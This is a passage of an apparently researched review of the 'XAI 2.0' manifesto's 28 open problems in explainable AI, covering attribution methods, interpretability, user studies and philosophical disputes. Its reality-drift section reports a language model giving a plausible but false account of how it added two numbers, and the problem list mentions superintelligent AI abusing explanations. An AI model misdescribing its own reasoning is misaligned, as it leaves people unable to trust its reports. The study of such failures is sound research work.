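# The XAI 2.0 manifesto: its 28 open problems in explainable AI, the evidence behind them and its reception

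## What the manifesto is and how it was written

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on making the outputs or workings of AI systems understandable to people. The field grew along with machine learning. A system that learns from data, especially a deep neural network, can perform very well without even its builders knowing why a given input leads to a given output. This can be a legal problem as well as a scientific one. For example, a bank that rejects a loan application must be able to give the applicant a clear reason.

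*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2024) lists 28 unsolved problems in the field and suggests research on each. Its 19 authors call the list a manifesto. They use "XAI 2.0" for the kind of research they want to see, in which computer scientists work with philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and others. They complain that earlier researchers tended to look at open problems from inside a single discipline.

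### A classifier that looked at the watermark

In one example from the paper, an explanation can reveal that an image classifier trained to recognise horses is relying on a copyright watermark, which appears on many of the horse photographs in its training data. Such a classifier will score well on more photographs from the same collection but may fail on horse photographs without the watermark. Researchers call it a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it.

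An attribution method can expose the fault by scoring how much each input feature contributed to an output. For a photograph, the scores form a heatmap over the pixels. If the heatmap is bright on the watermark and not on the horse, a viewer can see that something is wrong.

The heatmap explains a single prediction, so it is a local explanation. A global explanation covers the whole model, for instance by showing that it relies on watermarks for the entire horse category. Longo and colleagues regard this as the only such distinction on which the field agrees.

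The heatmap is also a post-hoc explanation, since the developers make it after the model has been trained. They could instead have built an ante-hoc explainable model, which people can understand from the start. A small decision tree is the usual example. It reaches its output through a short series of questions about the input, which a person can follow down the branches. The XAI 2.0 manifesto recommends such models over opaque ones "whenever possible", though it concedes that keeping a tree both simple and accurate is difficult.

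Post-hoc methods also differ in which models they work on. A model-agnostic method works on any model because it needs only the inputs and outputs. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), for example, varies the input and records how the output changes. A model-specific method works only on certain kinds of model. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, needs a neural network because it traces an output back through the network's layers.

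The watermark is an easy case because the viewer can almost tell from the picture alone what the model responded to. But if a heatmap highlights the teeth of a 20-year-old whom a model has labelled "young adult", the viewer still does not know whether the model responded to the whiteness of the teeth or to the smile. Much of the manifesto concerns this gap between what a method produces and what a person understands, which more computing power alone will not close.

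### The authors and their method

Luca Longo, the first and corresponding author, was at Technological University Dublin when the paper appeared. The 19 authors work in 14 countries, mostly in Europe but also including Australia, Colombia, Japan and South Korea. They describe their group as drawing on philosophy, psychology, human–computer interaction and computer science. On a web page about the paper, co-author Mario Brcic gives a slightly different list that includes law and cognitive science.

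The affiliations lean more heavily towards computing than either list suggests. Andrés Páez and Timo Speith belong to philosophy departments, and Gianclaudio Malgieri to a centre for law and digital technologies. Most of the other 16 work in computing, engineering or mathematics departments or in AI research institutes, and nobody lists a psychology department. Affiliation is only a rough guide to expertise, though. Longo has doctorates in both neuroscience and AI, according to *Luca Longo*, a profile from NOVA IMS, a university school in Lisbon. The absence of the large AI companies may be more telling. The manifesto cites OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic for their work on reverse-engineering neural networks, but no author lists any of the three as an employer.

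Longo and colleagues write very little about how they made the list. Experts from different disciplines "were brought together to get different perspectives on XAI", and they produced 28 problems in nine categories. Longo and colleagues report no vote, survey, ranking or systematic literature search, and they do not describe how they chose the experts or settled disagreements. The statement of contributions lists all 19 authors under conceptualisation, investigation, methodology, validation and editing, and only Longo under the original draft. The entries for the other 18 are identical, so it is unclear who proposed which problem.

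The list carries some weight because 19 researchers with long records in the field were willing to put their names to it, but it is not evidence of how widely other researchers share their view or how strongly the 19 agreed among themselves. In a Delphi study, a common method for pooling expert opinion, panel members rate each item anonymously over several rounds, and the organisers publish the level of agreement. Without such figures, readers cannot tell a problem that every author thought urgent from one that a single author proposed and the rest let stand. The problems are not numbered in order of importance, and a different panel might have written a rather different list.

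The literature behind the list has a similar slant. The paper includes a table of 29 earlier reviews of XAI, 16 of which were written at least partly by one or more of its 19 authors. This is partly a sign of competence, since the group wrote a good share of the literature. It also means that the group was largely surveying its own work, so its favourite topics were more likely to be included than topics it had never studied.

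Longo and colleagues call the manifesto "a proposal open to discussion" and, at the end, a "call for consensus", so they are asking for agreement, not reporting it. Lancaster University records the article as peer-reviewed, and the University of Granada classes it as a "Short Survey". Peer reviewers can check whether the literature supports a claim, but they cannot supply a selection procedure after the problems have been chosen. The case for each of the 28 problems therefore has to rest on the work the manifesto cites for it, which ranges from counts of published experiments to arguments about machines that do not yet exist.

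Longo also founded and chairs the World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence, which has several links to the manifesto, though these don't show that the manifesto was a product of the conference. The first meeting took place in Lisbon in July 2023, three months before the authors posted their preprint. The two also had similar aims, as the organisers invited work on open challenges from several disciplines in their call for papers, *xAI 2023*. The manifesto also cites an essay, "Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!", from the conference proceedings, which Longo edited (dblp, *xAI 2023*, 2023).

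No further connection between the manifesto and the conference is documented. Neither the call for papers nor *Preface* (Longo, 2023), which introduces the papers from the conference's smaller tracks, mentions a manifesto. In the manifesto's acknowledgements, the authors thank only their funders. On this evidence, the manifesto is a statement by 19 individuals, one of whom runs the conference.

### The 28 problems

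Each entry in the manifesto has a description of the problem, followed by "solution ideas". The table lists the problems in their published order, with the paper's section numbers.

| Category | No. | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations for new types of AI | 3.1.1 | Explaining generative models, including large language models |
| | 3.1.2 | Explaining models that several parties train together |
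| Improving current methods | 3.2.1 | Making attribution methods more dependable |
| | 3.2.2 | Improving algorithms that learn human concepts |
| | 3.2.3 | Removing artefacts from examples generated as explanations |
| | 3.2.4 | Keeping explanations stable when the input changes slightly |
| Clarifying concepts | 3.3.1 | Agreeing on what "explainability" and related terms mean |
| | 3.3.2 | Working out how XAI relates to trustworthiness |
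| | 3.3.3 | Settling what it means to understand an AI system |
| Evaluation | 3.4.1 | Testing explanations on people |
| | 3.4.2 | Finding common measures for XAI methods |
| | 3.4.3 | Overcoming the weaknesses of studies with people |
| Human-centredness | 3.5.1 | Making explanations that non-experts understand |
| | 3.5.2 | Explaining through concepts instead of raw features |
| | 3.5.3 | Coping with AI concepts that people cannot grasp ("reality drift") |
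| | 3.5.4 | Finding causes, so that people can act on explanations |
| Multi-dimensionality | 3.6.1 | Combining explanations with evidence of safety, fairness and lawfulness |
| | 3.6.2 | Making it easier for disciplines to work together |
| Adjusting explanations | 3.7.1 | Fitting explanations to different stakeholders |
| | 3.7.2 | Fitting explanations to different fields of use |
| | 3.7.3 | Fitting explanations to different goals |
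| Negative impact | 3.8.1 | Preventing explanations from making decisions worse |
| | 3.8.2 | Setting criteria for when an explanation is wrong |
| | 3.8.3 | Stopping people from abusing explanations |
| | 3.8.4 | Stopping superintelligent AI from abusing explanations |
| Societal impact | 3.9.1 | Attributing AI-generated work and detecting plagiarism |
| | 3.9.2 | Making models forget a person's data on request |
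| | 3.9.3 | Reducing the power imbalance between individuals and companies |

The problems differ widely in kind. Problem 3.2.1 is a technical defect that an engineer could try to fix, 3.3.3 is a question that philosophers have argued over for decades, and 3.6.2 is about how academics organise their work. The problems also overlap. Longo and colleagues acknowledge that many could fit in more than one category, and concepts that people can understand appear in 3.2.2 as something for an algorithm to learn and in 3.5.2 as something to build explanations from. The total of 28 depends on how Longo and colleagues divided the problems, and they had divided them differently a few months earlier.

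### From preprint to published paper

The XAI 2.0 manifesto appeared as a preprint on 30 October 2023. *Information Fusion* received the manuscript on 2 November and a revised version on 22 January 2024. The journal accepted the paper on 12 February, put it online on 15 February and printed it in volume 106.

The preprint lists 27 problems. The published version adds problem 3.1.2, on distributed and collaborative learning, in which several computers or organisations train a model together while each keeps its own data. An explanation of such a model must not reveal any participant's data. It is also hard to trace what each participant contributed, because they update the model repeatedly and at different times.

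Some problems were renumbered between the preprint and the published paper, so a number from the preprint can lead to the wrong problem in the published version. Problem 3.1.2 in the preprint was about concept-based learning algorithms, which the authors then described as a new form of AI that still lacked good explanations. In the published paper they treat the same algorithms as a way of producing explanations, and the problem is now 3.2.2, among the current methods that need improvement. The order of the categories also changed. Human-centredness now comes before multi-dimensionality, and clarifying concepts before evaluation, so 3.3.1, which was about testing explanations on people, is now about terminology.

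The published paper adds the definitions of local, post-hoc and model-agnostic explanation and the table of reviews. It also replaces "interpretability" and "transparency" in many places, to avoid words that different researchers use in different senses. Some material from the preprint was cut. The preprint has a passage on neural scaling laws, which relate a property of a network, such as its number of layers, to its performance. The passage gives the general form *y* = *a*·*x*^α, with *a* and α constant, and adds that explainability might level off as models grow while general ability keeps rising. The published version omits both the formula and the remark. The remark is the greater loss because it described something researchers could measure.

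In three places the new wording reverses the sense of the old:

- **3.4.1.** In the preprint it is "difficult" to compare types of explanation and find the most effective. In the published paper it is "not difficult". The sentence stands in a list of obstacles to evaluation, where only the earlier wording fits.
- **3.5.2.** The preprint describes AI systems as often relying on features that are "hard to grasp for humans". These have become "features that humans can grasp", although the point of the passage is that people and AI systems decide differently.
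- **3.6.1.** According to the preprint, it may not be worth much effort to explain the decisions of a model that is "not accurate, not lawful, or not fair". The published phrase is "inaccurate, lawful, or unfair", which puts lawfulness among the faults.

These are almost certainly mistakes, not changes of mind. Other edits look just as mechanical. The preprint urges restraint in building "powerful super-intelligent systems", which the published paper changes to "robust super-intelligent systems". It also changes "as a reference", describing the use of a reconstructed image, to "as a Ref." A person or a program seems to have swapped words without checking the resulting sentences. The published text on these three problems is worth checking against the preprint before quoting it.

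The published version repeats a mistake from the preprint. In the closing summary of the nine categories, the entry for category 8, on the negative impact of XAI, begins with adjusting explanations "to different stakeholders". That task belongs to category 7, where it also appears. In category 8 it replaces problem 3.8.1, the danger that explanations make decisions worse, so the summary contains only 27 distinct problems.

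## Problems that rest on tests of models and studies with people

Researchers can study twelve of the 28 problems by experiment, some by testing models alone and others by comparing people's decisions with and without explanations. The studies with people have given clearer results so far. Explanations usually do little to improve the accuracy of people who already see the AI's prediction, and they sometimes reduce it.

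### Language models

A large language model passes information through layers of artificial neurons, each of which outputs a number. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes their outputs harder to interpret. Longo and colleagues list this as an obstacle in problem 3.1.1, along with the models' enormous size and the fact that most XAI methods suit only classification and regression.

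The likely cause is superposition, in which a network packs more concepts into a layer than the layer has neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. "Dog" activates neuron 1, "bridge" activates neuron 2, and "tax" activates both. As long as few texts are about both dogs and bridges, the network can treat joint activity as "tax" and will rarely be wrong. But a researcher who looks only at neuron 1 will see it respond to both dogs and taxes.

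A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. It is a second network that turns the activations *x* of the first into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, and then rebuilds *x* from that list. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*fᵢ*|

where *x̂* is the rebuilt version. The first term penalises poor rebuilding. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the use of many features at once. In the example, one "tax" feature describes joint activity more cheaply than "dog" and "bridge" together, so training tends to give each concept its own feature.

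The manifesto's main proposal for language models is mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse-engineering a network to find the computations it performs. Longo and colleagues noted that it had shown promise only "at small model scales and for toy problems", but that description soon went out of date. In May 2024 Anthropic used sparse autoencoders, a tool of mechanistic interpretability, to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When the researchers amplified a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge, which showed that the feature influenced the output rather than just correlating with it.

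In March 2025 Anthropic traced chains of features through a newer commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found that it selects possible rhymes before it writes a line of verse. The researchers judged that their tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That month, a Google DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple linear classifier at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts.

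### Models that several parties train

Suppose three hospitals train a model together without sharing patient records, as in problem 3.1.2. An explanation made up of the most similar training cases would show one hospital's patient records to another. Even if explanations give only feature scores, an outsider with enough of them may be able to work out whether a particular record was in the training data.

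Longo and colleagues suggest that each hospital compute explanations on its own data and share only a summary. This approach is simple, but a summary of very few patients can still identify someone, and averaging can hide real differences between the hospitals.

They also suggest multi-party computation, which lets the hospitals calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. To add up three feature scores, a hospital with a score of 6 splits it into random parts such as 11, −9 and 4, keeps one and sends one to each partner. The others do the same. Each hospital then adds up the parts it holds, and the three subtotals sum to the correct total. The total may still reveal something about the individual scores.

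Differential privacy limits what the result reveals. A procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and for any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

If ε is small, the hospitals would have been almost as likely to publish the same explanation without that person's data. Designers usually provide this privacy by adding random noise, so more privacy means a less exact explanation. Longo and colleagues offer all three proposals as ideas and report no test of how much useful detail remains.

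### Attribution methods

The difficulty in problem 3.2.1 is that the scores depend on settings that a user may never see. LIME and SHAP, both model-agnostic methods, can each give different scores when the inputs are varied over a different range. Other methods depend on a baseline, the reference input that represents an "absent" feature.

In an example that is not from the paper, a model computes *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ and the input is (1,1), so the output is 1. Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, divide the credit between the features. Calculating them involves starting at the baseline, switching the features to their actual values one at a time, recording what each switch adds to the output, and averaging over every possible order.

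| Order of switching | Baseline (0,0) | Baseline (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁, then *x*₂ | *x*₁ adds 0, *x*₂ adds 1 | *x*₁ adds 1, *x*₂ adds 0 |
| *x*₂, then *x*₁ | *x*₂ adds 0, *x*₁ adds 1 | *x*₂ adds 0, *x*₁ adds 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |

Both results are valid because each measures the inputs' contributions relative to a different baseline. With the baseline (0,1), *x*₂ already has its actual value, so it can't receive any credit.

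Longo and colleagues also cite an argument that Shapley values can mislead about the relative importance of features. In a second illustration, again not from the paper, a model outputs 1 whenever *x*₁ = 1. When *x*₁ = 0, it outputs 4 if *x*₂ = 0 and 0 if *x*₂ = 1. For the input (1,1), *x*₁ alone settles the output. This illustration uses an average over all four possible inputs, a common choice, instead of a single baseline. The average output is 1.5 with neither feature known, 1 with only *x*₁ known, 0.5 with only *x*₂ known and 1 with both known. Learning *x*₁ therefore changes the average by −0.5 if it comes first and by +0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. The value of *x*₂ is −0.5, so the whole difference from the average output is attributed to *x*₂, even though changing *x*₂ could not have changed the output for this input.

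The manifesto proposes a portfolio of methods that vote until they reach a majority view or, "even better", a list of hypotheses with their plausibilities. Voting does not help much in the multiplication example. If three methods out of five use the baseline (0,1), the majority gives all the credit to *x*₁. If one of the three changes its baseline, the majority result changes, although the model is the same. Averaging the original five gives 0.8 and 0.2, which answers neither question. Voting can cancel out independent random errors, such as those between repeated runs of LIME, but not a shared assumption. The list of hypotheses is more useful, as long as each entry states its baseline.

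### Unstable explanations and artefacts

Explanations can also vary when the settings stay the same. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that they may differ even for the same data and model. In Problem 3.2.4, Longo and colleagues add that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation. They propose combining explanations, estimating uncertainty, and using benchmarks to expose each method's biases.

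However, a stable explanation is not always a good one. If a model's output flips when one pixel changes, a faithful explanation should change too, and a method that returned the same heatmap for every photograph would be perfectly stable but useless. Longo and colleagues accept that a robust explanation needs a robust model, so they also point to "reveal to revise", a procedure in which developers use explanations to find a false cue such as the horse watermark, correct the model and check it again.

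Problem 3.2.3 concerns pictures that a generative model creates to show what a neuron or layer responds to. Distortions in such a picture may come from the generator or from something the classifier has learned. Longo and colleagues suggest comparing three images: the original photograph, a reconstruction from the classifier's internal activations, and a reference reconstruction by a separate model with the same architecture as the generator. If the reference closely matches the original, the generator probably didn't cause the distortions in the second image. Longo and colleagues concede that this method is tedious for lay users and hard to extend beyond autoencoders.

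### Concepts and counterfactuals

Even a stable, faithful heatmap only highlights pixels, whereas people think in concepts such as "whiskers". Problems 3.2.2 and 3.5.2 concern methods that try to explain predictions through such concepts. A concept bottleneck model first estimates a list of concepts its designers chose, then computes its output from those estimates alone, so a user can see which concepts the output is based on. For an existing model, researchers can collect pictures with and without stripes, for example, and find the direction in the network's activations that separates the two groups. This "concept activation vector" lets them measure how much a prediction depends on stripes.

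Both methods require someone to name the concepts in advance. Longo and colleagues object that labelled examples are expensive, that the list may omit the concept the model uses, and that some concepts differ between cultures. They suggest taking concepts from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, and letting users define their own. Sparse autoencoders need no list, but someone still has to label the features afterwards and may label them wrongly.

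Problem 3.5.4 is about explanations that people can act on. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of telling a rejected applicant that earning $1,000 more would have secured the loan. This explanation describes how the model decides, which may differ from what makes people likely to repay. For example, a model might have learned that people with a landline repay more often. An applicant could then get the loan by installing one, without becoming any more likely to repay it. Standard post-hoc methods cannot distinguish such a correlation from a cause.

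Longo and colleagues hope that generative models will produce more realistic counterfactuals and that researchers can connect models to causal graphs based on expert knowledge. Only the graphs address causation, and Longo and colleagues admit that finding causes in observational data is extremely difficult.

Counterfactuals have not yet proved better than other explanations at helping people decide. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles and found that the type of explanation (attribution, counterfactual or example) made no significant difference to task performance. But the analysis covered only classification tasks, which do not measure whether a rejected applicant can use the advice a counterfactual gives.

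### How often researchers test explanations on people

As evidence for problem 3.4.1, Longo and colleagues report that only 36 out of 127 works on counterfactual explanations used human evaluation. In the original survey, Keane and colleagues counted 36 out of 117, or 31%. The manifesto also states that "only 7% of them" tested alternative approaches, which reads as 7% of the 36, but the survey's figure is seven of the 100 papers that proposed a method. The manifesto's complaint still holds with the corrected figures, especially since Keane and colleagues also found that many of the user studies had too few participants or poor statistics.

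Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in a much larger search, reported in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Working with a librarian, they found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested human evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a study with people. The larger search covers many kinds of paper, some of which may not claim to help users, and it misses any study described in other words, so the lower rate doesn't show that testing collapsed between 2021 and 2025. Both counts still show that most researchers publish explanation methods without testing them on people.

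### When explanations make decisions worse

Problem 3.8.1 is the white-box paradox, in which an explanation leads users to reject correct advice or accept wrong advice. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* illustrates the first case with a hypothetical judge who rejects a plea agreement because the explanation lists the defendant's criminal record and unstable employment, even though the model predicts a low risk of reoffending.

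The manifesto cites *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), whose first author, Federico Cabitza, also co-wrote the manifesto. In the study, 12 radiologists assessed 240 knee scans with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. For half of the scans, they had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the advice. Half of the scans in each condition came with a heatmap. Without help, the four less specialised radiologists were right 77% of the time and the eight subspecialists 81%.

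| When the advice came | Radiologists | Advice only | Advice and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a first diagnosis | Less specialised | 84% | 73% |
| After a first diagnosis | Subspecialists | 85% | 80% |
| Before any diagnosis | Less specialised | 81% | 83% |
| Before any diagnosis | Subspecialists | 85% | 86% |

The drop from 84% to 73% comes from only four people, and the overall effect of heatmaps on accuracy was not statistically significant. However, among radiologists who had already made a correct diagnosis, those with a heatmap were significantly less likely to stick to it when the AI was wrong. In a companion study, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs) with written explanations. Accuracy hardly changed, but the explanations again made readers more likely to follow wrong advice.

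Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They had 1,626 people judge reviews or answer law-school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not improve results significantly over just showing the AI's confidence. The explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

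Haag's meta-analysis, which compared advice with and without explanations across 7,706 participants, found that explanations brought only a small extra gain. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller still. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the prediction itself accounted for most of the improvement on visual reasoning tasks, and the types of support that the researchers added to it did not differ significantly. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied on the AI more when they saw explanations written by a language model. In an exploratory analysis, however, much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong.

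Explanations may help more when people also get feedback on the correct answer, a possibility the manifesto does not mention. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies to see when a person with an AI outperforms the better of the two alone. With explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse (−0.31 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, it tended to do better (0.30, −0.18 to 0.48). That second interval includes zero, only 10 of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. The idea is still plausible, because people who never learn the right answer cannot find out when to trust an explanation.

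Longo and colleagues propose instead to withhold explanations where they do harm, or to present competing explanations for different answers, as opposing lawyers do in court. Bansal and colleagues had already tried something like the second approach in a pilot study with beer reviews. Highlighting the evidence for both a positive and a negative judgment reduced over-reliance, but people performed better overall when they saw only the evidence for the AI's prediction. In the main study, the AI explained the alternative answer only when its confidence was low, and this brought no significant improvement.

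### Metrics and simulated participants

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use computational metrics instead. In problem 3.4.2, Longo and colleagues call for a common set of these metrics. They recommend Quantus, a toolkit with more than 30 metrics in six categories. One typical metric measures how far a model's output falls when the pixels rated highest in a heatmap are deleted. They also recommend CLEVR-XAI, a dataset whose correct explanations are known in advance.

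These tools measure how well an explanation fits the model, but an explanation that fits well may not help a person. Keane and colleagues report that people wanted short counterfactuals but rated those with two or three changes much higher than those with one, whereas many researchers assume that a good counterfactual changes as few features as possible. Metrics also give a counterfactual a higher score for staying close to the original input, so changing a house from two rooms to 2.312 would score very well, even though no house can have 2.312 rooms.

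User ratings and comments can also be unreliable evidence of an explanation's quality. *Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022) analysed the ECG experiment, in which 40% of the explanations were deliberately wrong or irrelevant. The 44 readers did not rate these significantly lower than the correct ones, although the sample may have been too small to detect a modest difference. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a user scoring sleep recordings wrote that the explanation "was the confirmation for me", which could indicate either useful support or over-reliance. Researchers can use a metric to detect an unfaithful explanation that users like, but they need to test people's decisions to find out whether a faithful explanation misleads them.

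Longo and colleagues suggest adding AI-driven virtual participants to address problem 3.4.3, the small and unrepresentative samples in many user studies. Evidence that such participants match real people is mixed. In 2024, researchers led by Joon Sung Park at Stanford University built simulations of about 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In 2025, a team at Columbia University compared simulated and real individuals across 19 studies and found an average correlation of only about 0.2 between their answers. The simulated answers also varied less than the real ones, a serious flaw in a method meant to add diversity.

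Newer models may do better, but neither project tested how people respond to AI explanations. To be useful, simulated radiologists would have to abandon correct diagnoses about as often as the real ones did, and only a study with real radiologists could show whether they do. Until then, simulated participants are better suited to finding confusing questions in a draft study than to replacing human participants.

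## Problems that rest on arguments from philosophy, law and AI safety

The other 16 problems rest mainly on arguments. Experiments can inform these problems but can't settle all of them, because we can't measure what a bank owes a rejected applicant. The most practical proposal is that explanations should make claims that a test could prove wrong. In 2025 the EU's highest court suggested a type of explanation that makes such a claim.

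### Disputed words

Some researchers use "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms, while others distinguish them sharply. In problem 3.3.1, Longo and colleagues describe two camps. One considers definitions impossible, unnecessary or even harmful. The philosopher Maya Krishnan, for instance, argued in 2020 that "interpretability" is too vague to be a goal and that researchers should instead pursue the purposes behind it, such as preventing discrimination. Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl argued in 2022 that different groups mean different things by explainable AI, and that fixing one meaning too early could stifle research. The other camp proposes explicit definitions to distinguish the terms.

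Longo and colleagues take the second view. At a minimum, they want authors to state what they mean by such terms in each article. They would prefer to define the terms "once and for all" by collecting existing definitions and judging them against agreed criteria, and they warn that inventing new uses would probably add to the confusion. Yet problem 3.6.1 calls for "a novel, inclusive definition" of explainability, which researchers could break into measurable parts, as psychologists do with intelligence. The two proposals are compatible only if the new definition combines the existing uses, but it might then preserve the disagreement it was meant to end. The minimum rule seems better. Biologists have never agreed on one definition of "species", but they can work together as long as each states which definition they are using.

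Problem 3.3.2 involves a similar confusion, about how XAI relates to trustworthiness. Some researchers call trustworthiness a goal of XAI, some call XAI a part of trustworthiness, and others say explanations change people's beliefs about whether a system is trustworthy. These claims conflict less if one separates trust, an attitude of users, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. For example, a heatmap that reveals the horse classifier's reliance on a watermark lowers trust in the classifier, but the classifier itself is no better or worse until someone uses the heatmap to repair it. Longo and colleagues suggest drawing on the work of philosophers and psychologists who study trustworthiness in people and organisations.

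The XAI 2.0 manifesto assumes that XAI must contribute to trustworthiness, and at one point counts it among the seven requirements of the EU's expert group on AI, although the requirement on the group's list is transparency, which is broader. The philosopher Scott Robbins, whose 2019 paper the manifesto cites, doubts that a general demand for explainable AI makes sense. He argues that an explanation is useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision, and that such people could write ordinary rules instead of training a model. One possible reply is that a viewer can see that a watermark is a bad reason to call something a horse without being able to write rules that would recognise a horse.

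### Whether understanding needs true explanations

Explainability is usually defined in terms of understanding, but what counts as understanding is disputed (problem 3.3.3). Suppose a bank explains its neural network with a small decision tree that gives the same answer for 95% of applications. On the traditional view in philosophy, only true explanations provide understanding, so a tree that misdescribes the network provides none. Some philosophers hold instead that even a false account can provide understanding. For example, the ideal gas law helps people understand gases even though it falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. Views in between allow an account to contain some falsehoods as long as other parts are true.

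Longo and colleagues do not choose between these views, although their co-author Andrés Páez has argued elsewhere for a pragmatic approach. The choice matters in practice. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has objected that nobody can fully trust an explanation model that is wrong 10% of the time, or the model it explains. The philosopher Will Fleisher replied in 2022 that such explanations resemble idealised models in science, which misrepresent their subject but make it easier to understand.

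The comparison is imperfect. Physicists know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressures and low temperatures, but a rejected applicant can't tell whether theirs is one of the 5% of cases in which the tree and the network differ. The bank can check this and withhold the tree's explanation when they do. But even when both outputs are refusals, they may depend on different factors.

Local and global explanations may also provide different kinds of understanding. Longo and colleagues add a more modest kind, knowing which inputs go with which outputs, and suggest that it may be enough for most users. To find out, they want philosophers to clarify the concepts and researchers to study what people actually understand. XAI researchers have too often designed explanations that made sense mainly to other researchers.

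### Fitting explanations to people

Problem 3.5.1 starts from a review of social-science research in which the computer scientist Tim Miller concluded that people expect explanations to be social, contrastive and selective. That is, an explanation should suit the conversation, show why one thing happened instead of another, and give a few causes instead of all of them. A heatmap usually does none of this. Longo and colleagues suggest translating explanations into more familiar terms. For example, a reversible transformation can turn scores for thousands of separate instants in a sound recording, which mean little to a listener, into scores for high and low frequencies. They also suggest computational argumentation, a formal method in which reasons support or defeat one another, much as they do when people reason under uncertainty.

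Selective explanations carry a risk because someone has to choose what to leave out. The manifesto cites an argument that simple, incomplete explanations are acceptable in most cases, unless people urgently need the full account. A rejected applicant may need it, since the omitted reason could be the unlawful one.

Problems 3.7.1 to 3.7.3 concern tailoring explanations to stakeholders, domains and goals. In the manifesto's loan example, a data scientist who wants a more accurate model needs technical details such as feature importance, a regulator needs measures of fairness, and the applicant needs a clear reason for the refusal. Needs also differ by domain, since a patient's details are crucial to a clinical decision but a passenger's matter little to a self-driving car, which above all has to obey traffic rules. Longo and colleagues propose guidelines for each domain and interactive explanations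 that people can refine. However, tailoring makes it easier to tell each audience what it wants to hear. One safeguard would be to require that all explanations of a decision be consistent, so that the bank could not tell the applicant that the reason was income and tell the regulator that it was postcode.

In problem 3.6.1, Longo and colleagues want explanations to come with evidence that the system is safe, fair and lawful. They propose a trustworthiness score that would determine the length of explanations, so that less trustworthy systems give longer justifications and highly trustworthy ones give simple explanations. This seems backwards, because a long justification from an unreliable system could persuade people to accept its mistakes, as in the white-box paradox. They had also just argued that explaining an inaccurate or unfair model may not be worth much effort. A low score would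 be a better reason to repair the system or stop using it than to lengthen its justifications. A single score could also let good results on safety hide poor results on fairness.

Such evidence requires lawyers and psychologists as well as engineers, but researchers struggle to keep up with the literature even in their own discipline (problem 3.6.2). Longo and colleagues propose a shared platform that sorts research from all the disciplines, a common glossary, and grants for joint projects. The grants may matter most, because a platform does not give researchers a reason to read outside their field.

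### From reality drift to false reassurance

A glossary helps only if the relevant concepts are ones that people can grasp. "Reality drift", the subject of problem 3.5.3, is the possibility that AI systems will come to use concepts that cannot be conveyed to people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. As AI systems become more capable, their decisions become more intricate, and they may start to rely on concepts that people cannot grasp.
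2. Human concepts are then no longer enough to describe what the systems respond to.
3. People can follow an explanation only if it uses concepts they can grasp, so any explanation they can follow will leave out or distort part of the real process.
4. People cannot compare the explanation with the real process, so they judge it by how plausible it sounds.
5. A plausible explanation can therefore reassure them without being true.

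The first step is speculative, and Longo and colleagues give no example of such a concept. But some unfamiliar concepts can be taught. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The players then did better on similar positions, though four players are too few to show that every machine concept can be taught.

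A model can give a plausible but false explanation even when its actual method is easy to understand. When Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. Inside the network, one path had estimated the total while another worked out the last digit.

Longo and colleagues doubt that humans and machines can simply develop new shared concepts, because the two store and process information differently. They propose research on ontologies (formal catalogues of concepts and their relations) that adapt as the systems change but stay within the limits of human understanding. They also want rules that make someone accountable for how AI systems perform, especially in critical situations, and argue that this requires falsifiable explanations.

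### What would prove an explanation wrong

An explanation is falsifiable if some test could show it to be wrong. In problem 3.8.2, Longo and colleagues point out that a wrong explanation can shift blame to people who did nothing wrong. Without criteria for when an explanation is wrong, nobody can hold its makers to account. They take the idea of falsifiability from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must rule something out. But they do not work out a test for any type of explanation.

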